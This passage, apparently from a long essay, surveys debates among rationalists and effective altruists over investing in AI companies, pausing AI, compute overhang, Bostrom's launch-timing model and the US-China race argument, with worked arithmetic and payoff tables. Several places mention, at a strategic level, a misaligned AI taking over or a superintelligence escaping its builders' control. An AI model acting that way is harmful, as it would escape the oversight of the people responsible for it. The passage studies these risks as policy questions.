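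Later, on LessWrong, he defended his stake in Anthropic for a different reason. He wrote that his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the profits on AI safety. He thought Anthropic would have found other investors without him, because prominent founders have no trouble raising money. Getting richer lets him give more away, and he thinks his donations matter most if AI advances quickly.

Tallinn accepted that this policy was open to criticism under *functional decision theory*, or FDT. Under FDT, you choose a policy for everyone who reasons as you do, not only for yourself. An investor who follows FDT can't excuse herself by saying that others will provide the money, because they may be making the same excuse.

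Wei Dai, another longtime LessWrong writer, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn assumed he had been following FDT, but Wei Dai said he was too unsure how to apply the theory to real decisions. He had declined because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased existential risk, or become biased in the company's favour. Tallinn agreed that the signal was a serious concern. He had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky around the time he invested, but he still couldn't see that the world would have been better if he had refused.

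They also disagreed about how many people FDT would cover. Wei Dai thought that people differ so much in their attitudes to risk, money and ethics that hardly any two of them reason alike. Tallinn thought that he and Wei Dai might plausibly count as reasoning alike. One of them invested and the other refused, which suggests that Wei Dai was right.

Investors can coordinate without FDT by agreeing to stay out. One reader argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up if people worried about AI had refused to support it from the beginning. Tallinn replied that the company would have raised the same amount, perhaps on better terms. But he thought that having investors known for caring about safety might have helped it recruit its first staff. If so, the endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy's critics had said the same of its grant to OpenAI.

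When another reader asked Wei Dai whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times his money, he said no. At that rate, $100,000 would have become $35 million, but he doubted he could have found enough people to give it to without doing more harm than good. He had often regretted past attempts to direct money to others. He had wanted MIRI to campaign for a pause when it was still trying to build a safe AI. Now that it was campaigning for a pause, he thought it was too confident about misalignment and paid too little attention to other dangers.

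Tallinn's policy works only if he can sell his shares in time to spend the money. He admitted that this was difficult while the companies were private and that the policy wouldn't work well if advanced AI arrived very soon. Anthropic's stock market listing should make selling easier. But another LessWrong writer argued that donors worried about AI already had too much of their wealth in Anthropic. If the company does extremely well, they will all have far more to give at the same time, and each extra dollar will do less good. A critic on the EA Forum predicted that Anthropic's newly rich shareholders would fund technical researchers who work alongside AI companies and give very little to campaigns to shut the companies down.

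## Slowing AI down as a goal

Campaigns to shut down AI companies are fairly new. For years, rationalists and effective altruists who feared AI did safety research, took jobs at these companies, or just avoided speeding the technology up themselves. In August 2022 Scott Alexander wrote that the most common question readers asked him about AI safety was why people worried about superintelligence weren't fighting the companies trying to build it.

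### Why few people tried

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander begins his answer by imagining a world where oil executives and environmental campaigners belong to one happy community and go to the same parties. He thought AI safety really was like this. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest builders of advanced AI.

Alexander mostly defended the arrangement. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to the ones capable of shame, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, Facebook or Salesforce might take the lead and care less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He had made up the dates, and he admitted that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060, in which case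 the extra 30 years could transform alignment research. His objection is therefore much stronger against a campaign that would delay superintelligence by four years than against one that would delay it by thirty.

Alexander also valued the goodwill of the companies, which paid for safety research and gave researchers access to their latest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly toward safety work, and he feared that a campaign against their field would make them see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He considered a broad political coalition, and even a law allowing only three big companies to work on AGI, very slowly. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated that idea but would have accepted it. He found the argument for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

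### Grace's reply

Four months later, in "Let's think about slowing down AI", Grace accused the movement of a double standard. Its members had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but they thought it was delusional to ask researchers and governments to hold back. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI would help, and she wanted people to think about it properly before giving up on the idea.

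She counted many measures besides a worldwide ban as ways of slowing AI. Funders could move money from risky projects to safer ones, chip makers could choose their customers, and researchers could agree in advance on which results would make them stop. A journal could record who had made a discovery without publishing the details, much as physicists did in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from Germany.

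Grace had collected other people's objections for months, and she answered many of them:

- Slowing AI is futile because it would buy only a year or two. She replied that each extra year gives eight billion people time to do something useful, and that opinion can change quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020.
- Campaigners would have to convince almost everyone. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would achieve a decent slowdown, though she had little evidence for this. Strangers also seemed to grasp the danger easily, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago.
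- Regulators don't understand AI. She thought they didn't need to, since ignorant rules slow industries down all the time, usually by accident.
- A campaign would betray friends at the AI companies. She pointed out that these friends don't want to destroy the world either. In a survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–10%.
- If AI research stopped, it might never restart. She found this fear so strange that she suspected she was missing part of the reasoning.

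Her answer about regulators overlooks that clumsy rules can slow safety research too. Suppose again that AGI is 10 years away and alignment research needs 12. If clumsy rules make both take 50% longer, AGI arrives in 15 years and alignment research finishes in 18, so the shortfall grows from two years to three. A slowdown reduces the shortfall only if it slows safety work less than it slows capability work.

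An early critic on LessWrong thought Grace also overestimated how much support she could expect. Public concern about AI was weaker than concern about climate change or nuclear war, and even that stronger concern had not stopped countries from burning coal or keeping nuclear missiles. The critic wanted to persuade scientists and officials first, with better evidence of the danger. Another reader replied that governments had held back genetically modified crops with even less public pressure, because the crops were new and nobody depended on them. Fossil fuels are much harder to give up because the whole economy runs on them. If that is the important difference, slowing AI gets harder as more businesses come to rely on it.

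### Technologies that people held back

Grace listed nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning among the counterexamples to the common view that nobody can stop a valuable technology. In the 1970s biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and then wrote rules for the rest at a conference at Asilomar in California. Cloning or genetically altering people might make a country more competitive, yet countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided it without a treaty. China imprisoned someone who edited the genes of babies.

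Some restraint has been very harmful. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that governments can hold back something valuable for decades, and that they can be wrong to do so.

Technologies are sometimes delayed even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial infections at the time. Grace concluded that economic forces are weaker than people think.

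She also pointed out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because nobody wants to eat it. If building AI would kill the builder, accurate information might be enough to stop everyone. One reader objected that a slightly better AI is usually useful and harmless, and that nobody knows which improvement will be fatal. If 99 companies think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that one can still take it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it makes coordinating on AI much harder than coordinating on not eating sand.

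### The overhang objection

Christiano worried that holding back RLHF would create an overhang. Computing power that builds up unused during a slowdown can also create one, by allowing a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose the largest training run this year uses one unit of computing power, and the amount a company can afford doubles every year. Governments then ban any larger run until year 4. The table shows the largest possible training run in each year, depending on what happens to the supply of chips during the pause.

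| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Pause, chips double every year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Pause, chips double every two years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Pause, no growth in chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the supply of chips keeps growing as before, a 16-unit model arrives in year 4 with or without the pause. The pause removes the 2-, 4- and 8-unit models, which might have given people some warning of what was coming. It still helps if the danger begins at 4 units, because it delays the first model at least that large from year 2 to year 4. If researchers also keep finding methods that each year halve the computing power needed for a given result, the jump in year 4 is equivalent to a factor of 256 (16 × 16).

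Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued that slowing AI now would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. He also worried that if the public demanded limits on "AGI companies", the limits might apply to companies that admit to building AGI and employ safety teams, but not to a company that calls its systems "powerful tools".

The table also contains the main reply to the overhang objection, which is that a pause can restrict chips as well as training. Even a pause on training alone would probably slow chip production somewhat, since chip makers have less reason to expand if their customers can't train bigger models. Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, wrote that restraint by the leading companies only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky and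 Soares now propose a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

A ban that broad answers the objection but is far harder to enforce, because inspectors can count data centres but can't easily tell what a mathematician is working on at home. A narrower ban could backfire. One of Grace's readers guessed that forbidding training runs that cost more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would look for better algorithms instead of building bigger models.

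A related objection is that people have a limited ability to slow AI and should save it until the systems are nearly dangerous, when they can learn more from safety research. Grace thought this could be right but knew of no decisive analysis either way.

### From an essay to campaigns

A later reviewer of Grace's essay guessed that it had been very influential. The reviewer and many others began to treat slowing AI as a goal around the time it came out. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT only three weeks earlier, so the essay may have benefited from a change already under way.

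In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. Two months later Amodei, Hassabis and Altman signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but didn't ask anyone to stop, which made it much easier for them to sign.

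In September 2023, the EA Forum held a debate about pausing AI development. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would probably backfire, partly because of overhang and partly because alignment researchers learn by working with capable models. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, preferred a brief pause to an indefinite one and warned that campaigners might bring about the latter by accident. Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's American organisation, wanted to take the argument to the public.

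PauseAI and a smaller group, Stop AI, want development to halt now. They disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, but that disagreement would matter only after a halt. Many effective altruists keep their distance from both groups. In one EA Forum discussion, several people described the campaigners as fringe and objected to their inflammatory language.

The reviewer of Grace's essay objected that campaigners had gained support by saying that AI would take jobs, break copyright law, spread disinformation and ruin romance. People could use similar arguments against much new technology, and the reviewer thought technology had been the main reason for humanity's success. The reviewer still thought allying with people who hold these worries was probably a good idea, but found it hard to do so without gradually adopting their beliefs.

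Alexander had imagined such a coalition in 2022. The LessWrong critic who doubted that the public cared enough also doubted that the allies would ask for the right things. Someone who worries about privacy and thinks talk of extinction is nonsense will ask for privacy rules, not limits on model size. An illustrator who objects to companies training on her pictures may help slow AI for a while, but she has no reason to continue once they pay her.

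Polls don't show clearly how much public support a slowdown has. Grace cites a nationally representative British survey that asked about eight visions of AI's future. Only two produced more excitement than concern, one in which AI makes life easier and one in which it extends life. But people can be anxious about a technology without wanting to stop it, and the results she reports don't show how many would support a pause.

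### Two camps or two plans

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, promoted a statement against building superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. He had invited the heads of all the American frontier AI companies to sign it, and none did. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) divided the people worried about AI into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", reasoning that someone will build it anyway and that their own company or country should get there first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. He thought Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines.

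One person at a leading company told Tegmark that he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career. Tegmark therefore invited employees to promise privately that they would sign if, say, five or ten colleagues did too. This is a sensible way to handle a stag hunt, because nobody has to go first.

One person who urged OpenAI's staff to feel free to sign a call for a ban on superintelligence explained why he wouldn't sign it himself. He said that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban would drive companies and countries to work on it in secret. Tegmark thought experts could settle the wording once there was political will for a ban. His response addresses the objection about definitions but not the one about secrecy, which depends on whether inspectors could find a hidden project.

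Other readers disliked the division because it groups people who never want superintelligence with people who want it later. It also has no obvious place for someone who would pause only at a particular danger sign. In the EA Forum's informal poll, pausing only at such a sign was almost as popular as pausing immediately.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025) proposed replacing Tegmark's question with a distinction between two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The author saw no need for anyone to choose a side, since a person can think Plan 1 is unlikely to succeed and still be glad that someone is trying it. The author feared that Tegmark's question would push sincere Plan 2 researchers closer to people who want to win for status and have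 convinced themselves that they are the safest builders.

The author also claimed that Plan 2 gets far more money, but gave no figures. Suppose that it gets $50 for every $1 that goes to Plan 1, and that each doubling of a plan's budget adds the same amount to its chance of success. If doubling Plan 2's budget adds ten times as much as doubling Plan 1's, the next dollar still does five times as much good in Plan 1 (50/10). This is the usual effective altruist argument for neglected causes, and it applies even to donors who think that a pause is unlikely.

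In a comment on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one reader listed reasons a pause might do harm, although he wanted as much international coordination as possible. He argued that a long pause might become unstable, that the bureaucracy needed to enforce it might stifle other research, and that governments might never agree to one until they had seen a frightening demonstration. Another reader noted that the two plans can conflict directly. Someone who has given up on stopping the race and expects alignment to be manageable may want their own side to go faster. Donors can support both plans, but a frontier company has to choose between slowing down and speeding up.

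### The case for going faster

Some effective altruists think that delay is the bigger danger. Barnett still considers himself an effective altruist, because he cares about evidence and doesn't favour people of his own nationality or species. He complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value in the movement, even though it depends on uncertain factual claims. He also said that a pause campaigner had called him a traitor. A critic replied that Barnett had gone beyond academic disagreement by founding a company to automate work. That reply doesn't address his main argument, which is about the benefits to people alive today.

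Bostrom, whose book had made many people afraid of superintelligence, worked out that argument mathematically in 2026. He compared humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years. If launching it immediately carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

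(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33% (1 − 40/60). If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would rise to 67%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a pause want to launch later. Bostrom therefore also calculated how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose, for example, the risk is 20% now, 15% in a year and 14% the year after. He assumes people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before AGI arrives. If developers launch now, a person alive today has an 80% chance of surviving and benefiting. The chance is 82.9% (0.975 × 0.85) after a one-year wait and 81.8% after two years, so waiting one year is best.

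But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model's rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but greatly exaggerates how many people would die in the first years of a pause. At 0.8%, waiting one year gives 84.3% and waiting two years gives 84.6%, so the second year becomes worthwhile. A more realistic death rate would lengthen the short delays that Bostrom recommends, though it wouldn't justify waiting forever.

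The delays he finds best are mostly under ten years. Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast, so the longest delays are best when research moves at a moderate speed. He recommends against ever launching only if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it. Young and comfortable people should want to wait longer than people who are old, sick or poor.

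Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a system capable of AGI to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using the system widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* with the advice to "go for it", but added that pausing might make sense at the very end.

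Hurrying to AGI and then pausing would be harder for a company with competitors than for Bostrom's decision-maker, who has no rivals. The company would have to pause just when its competitors were closest to catching up and had the most to gain. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and a pause that depends on first winning a race is one of the hardest to run well.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now, and in the LessWrong version Bostrom emphasised that other important factors would affect the best date overall. If AGI would save everyone who would otherwise die, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. Counting only the living, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If another 800 billion people could live in the future and are counted too, a cut of less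 than 0.01 percentage points is enough. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future people count.

Someone can reject the case for accelerating AI without caring about future generations. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, called that case "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worried that the race to superintelligence would kill him before he reached 65.

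Grace had also questioned whether people must choose between slowing AI and living longer, because she thought specialised medical AI might help with ageing without anyone building AGI. Bostrom accepts that such progress would change his answer. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would carry roughly the same risk as waiting ten years does now. Anyone campaigning for a long pause therefore has a good reason to exempt medical AI, and perhaps to help fund it.

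## The argument from competition with China

Bostrom's imaginary decision-maker can choose the best moment to pause because nobody else is building superintelligence. Americans who oppose a slowdown usually answer that somebody else is, or soon will be, and that it is China. Their argument has four premises:

1. China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first, or soon will be.
2. It could succeed if the United States slowed down.
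3. Its success would be worse than the extra danger that comes from racing.
4. The two countries can't make an agreement that each could check the other was keeping.

The argument needs all four. If the fourth is false, for example, the two countries could slow down together.

### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give a country billions of automated scientists, who could do decades of military research in a few years. He compared this advantage to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000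 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable them.

A dictator with this technology could also make his rule permanent, using robot police who never disobey and lie detectors that almost never fail. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to get there first, but without ignoring safety. He thought it might have to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems, and that only a country with a comfortable lead could risk the delay. He considered a two-year lead sufficient but thought a two-month lead would leave no room for caution.

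Amodei proposed something similar in an October 2024 essay. He wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and achieve "robust military superiority", while sharing AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Those aims conflict unless something slows the autocracies, which is why he emphasizes export controls so heavily.

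American officials have used the same language. A congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites both examples and is the fullest reply to the argument.

### What China is trying to do

Aschenbrenner described what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party took AGI seriously, but he didn't claim that China was already racing. He said he didn't know the party's intentions. He expected it to take AGI seriously once AI companies were earning huge sums and AI was starting to do the work of software engineers.

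In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. A country that thought its survival was at stake would probably have invested more and restricted the movement of researchers and models. They also cited research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign in China's public rhetoric or visible spending that it was racing to build AGI.

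That is decent evidence about mid-2025, but a lot has changed since. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, which is one of the signs Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to notice. A government that decided to sprint would also have good reason to hide it. So China's leaders may have changed their minds, and the evidence doesn't support confidence either way.

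China's AI companies are easier to observe than its government. After DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. The releases show what Chinese engineers can do, but a company can build a good chatbot whether or not its government wants superintelligence.

American policy may also affect China's aims. Tegmark (2024) wrote in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West races, this "virtually guarantees" that China will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only that China is substantially less likely to race if the United States doesn't, which is easier to believe. Aschenbrenner could reply that commercial success will alert China whatever the US government says.

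### Szilárd and Ellsberg

Haydn Belfield's EA Forum post *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two occasions when the United States sprinted to beat a rival that wasn't sprinting. He wrote it to warn people who might one day support a crash programme to build AGI.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom and Szilárd believed he was racing Hitler. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. But in June 1942 Germany had decided against a serious programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and its arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear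 physicist, also couldn't rule out that a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere.

Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist who resigned for this reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

Daniel Ellsberg, later famous as a whistleblower, joined the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most of America's bombers on the ground. Ellsberg was so worried that he didn't join RAND's generous pension plan. In 1961 a secret estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States had about forty at the time and kept building more.

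Belfield guessed that these mistakes brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. He was also struck by how much RAND resembled the AI safety community. Its staff were brilliant, worked at all hours, argued bluntly and believed they were saving the world.

One reader thought Belfield was relying on hindsight, since the scientists of 1939 couldn't know that Hitler would decide against a bomb, and the consequences of being wrong were enormous. Belfield agreed that they were arguably right to start. He was more troubled that they continued after learning of Hitler's decision. Another reader objected to his choice of cases, because governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build its first atomic bomb, and it took four years. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary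 tale and wasn't claiming that mistaken sprints are more common than missed ones. In a later article he co-wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), he accepted that some sprints are justified and recommended gathering as much intelligence as possible about rivals' capabilities and intentions.

His advice is harder to apply to AI in 2026, because American companies are already sprinting. Belfield thought an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic alone has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, presumably over several years. People at these companies are therefore closer to Rotblat's position in 1944 than to Szilárd's in 1939. They have to decide whether to continue a project that is well under way, and they may not learn that a rival has dropped out.

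Racing by mistake would also be worse with AI than with the atomic bomb. The United States could build the bomb first and survive because the bomb stayed under American control. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first is in danger even if its rival never tried to build one.

### How large the American lead is

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an estimate that the United States has ten times as much computing power for AI as China. Scott Alexander calculates that the safety rules that campaigners are asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If this means losing 2% of America's computing power, the lead falls from 10 times to 9.8. If computing power in both countries doubles every year, this loss would set the United States back about 11 days.

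If the United States alone stopped all growth in its computing power while China's kept doubling every year, the American lead would fall from ten times to five after one year and disappear after 3.3 years. Someone who accepts every premise about China therefore has a reason to oppose a long pause by one country, but little reason to oppose safety tests. Alexander adds that most people who want a pause want China to pause too.

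In a policy paper about the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic also says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants strict export controls, so it isn't a neutral judge. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of who is ahead. DeepSeek got close to the frontier without matching the American industry's total resources, and a country with ten times as many chips could be years ahead or only months ahead.

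Aschenbrenner thought China could close the gap by building faster and by stealing. Over the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought its chips were good enough. He expected Western companies to stay well ahead in algorithms unless China stole theirs, which he thought would be trivially easy given their security in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the companies couldn't stop a determined government from stealing a finished model.

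If so, it isn't clear that racing helps. A faster American programme gives Chinese spies a better model to steal, much as the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. Better security protects the lead without speeding up development, and Aschenbrenner wanted it urgently. But Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if China can't keep up by spying, it has more reason to use force.

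### What the winner would get

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country. They argue that this is exactly what makes racing for it so dangerous. China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it was finished. The United States could avoid this in three ways, and each has a drawback:

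- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to.
- It might keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide.
- Its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could afford to be careful.

The 2026 paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Aschenbrenner would agree with much of this. He expected "tremendous" incentives to strike first and thought the final stage might take place during a world war, but he saw a large lead as the safest way through.

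A country that survives this stage could still lose control of what it has built. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it arrived suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But sudden progress also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have roughly half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more dangerous one replaces it. Laws and treaties would also lag behind, because legislators can't work twice as fast.

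Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" because he thinks developers will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He wants countries to develop *tool AI*, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific purposes, and to ban AGI until somebody can show that it is safe. He points out that regulators already require proof of safety for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour of flight. But people who think the control problem is nearly solved, including some of those in the race, won't accept that it is suicidal.

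Even a superintelligence that obeys its owners could be bad for democracy. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled an American superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. They think a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would stay democratic after building superintelligence quickly and in secret.

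Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner would dominate. Perhaps an AI system at level 30 could defeat a country whose best system is at level 15, but not one whose best is at level 29. In that case, coming second by a few months wouldn't be a disaster, so the United States could slow down a little. Aschenbrenner's argument for haste is strongest if a lead of a few months is decisive, which is also when a race would be most dangerous.

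### The break-even point

Suppose racing adds r percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone, and lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by v points. Let b be how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with an American one, on a scale from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as extinction). Racing is worthwhile if

v × b > r, so b > r/v

The table shows how bad a Chinese victory would have to be, as a percentage of how bad extinction would be.

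| Racing lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by | Racing adds 1 point of extinction risk | Adds 5 points | Adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 points | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 40 points | 2.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

In an example from Katzke and Futerman that fits the last column, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. Racing is then worthwhile if a Chinese victory is more than half as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about its own survival might think the two are equally bad, since it would cease to exist in both cases, and so it would build. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether an atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of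 the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

It is easy to overestimate v, because it is the amount by which racing *lowers* China's chance of winning. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning if the United States holds back. If an American sprint provokes China to sprint too, and China still has a 15% chance, racing has lowered that chance by only 5 percentage points. If racing also adds 5 points of extinction risk, it breaks even only if a Chinese victory is as bad as extinction.

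The value of r is also easy to overestimate, because a careless Chinese project could kill everyone too. Suppose it has a 40% chance of doing so, compared with 10% for a careful American project and 20% for a hurried one, and that racing cuts China's chance of finishing first from 50% to 25%. The total risk of extinction is then 25% whether the United States holds back (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%) or races (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20%). Racing adds no risk, so it is worthwhile if a Chinese victory would be even slightly worse than an American one. But if China also hurries in response, and the risk from its project rises to 50%, the total under racing becomes 27.5% and the break-even point is 10% (2.5/25).

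Nobody knows any of these numbers, and small changes to them reverse the answer. People also disagree about b for reasons that have little to do with AI. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may think life under a dictatorship is far better than death. But if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, a longtermist could count such a dictatorship as an existential catastrophe.

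One of Tegmark's readers thought this was the main disagreement between the two sides. The reader guessed that Amodei saw a 50–75% chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody acted to prevent it, and attributed to him a 5–25% estimate for AI catastrophe. The reader thought most people worried about AI would consider losing control more likely than permanent authoritarianism. If racing cut the chance of permanent authoritarianism from 50% to 25% but added 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction, it would be worthwhile for anyone who thought such a regime more than 40% as bad as extinction.

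### Whether a deal could hold

Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. With superintelligence, he thought, a few months of secret work might give one side a decisive advantage. He also argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would understand how much they could gain by cheating.

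Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply by changing the game's payoffs in stages. Each number is a country's payoff, and higher is better.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
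| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. In the last row, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below 67%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but their conclusion depends mostly on the final step. In the third row, racing is still the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their conclusion therefore requires cooperation to be valuable, and a treaty that nobody can enforce may not be. They also don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They do note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would make racing look worse than it does in the table. The table also gives both countries the same payoffs, although one may be well ahead of the other.

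Katzke and Futerman think inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation. They give joint restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a country should keep its side of the deal unless it thinks the other is more than 89% likely to cheat. They also think superintelligence would be easier to control by treaty than AI in general. Ordinary AI will soon be everywhere, and a military system can look just like a civilian one. But with current methods, a superintelligence project needs enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and no country's economy depends on superintelligence yet. They admit that checking compliance would become harder if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if developers could spread the training over many small sites.

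All this assumes that both governments think a race would probably ruin them. A leader who trusts his engineers to control a superintelligence is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and will cheat if he can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also found few concrete proposals for punishing a country that cheated.

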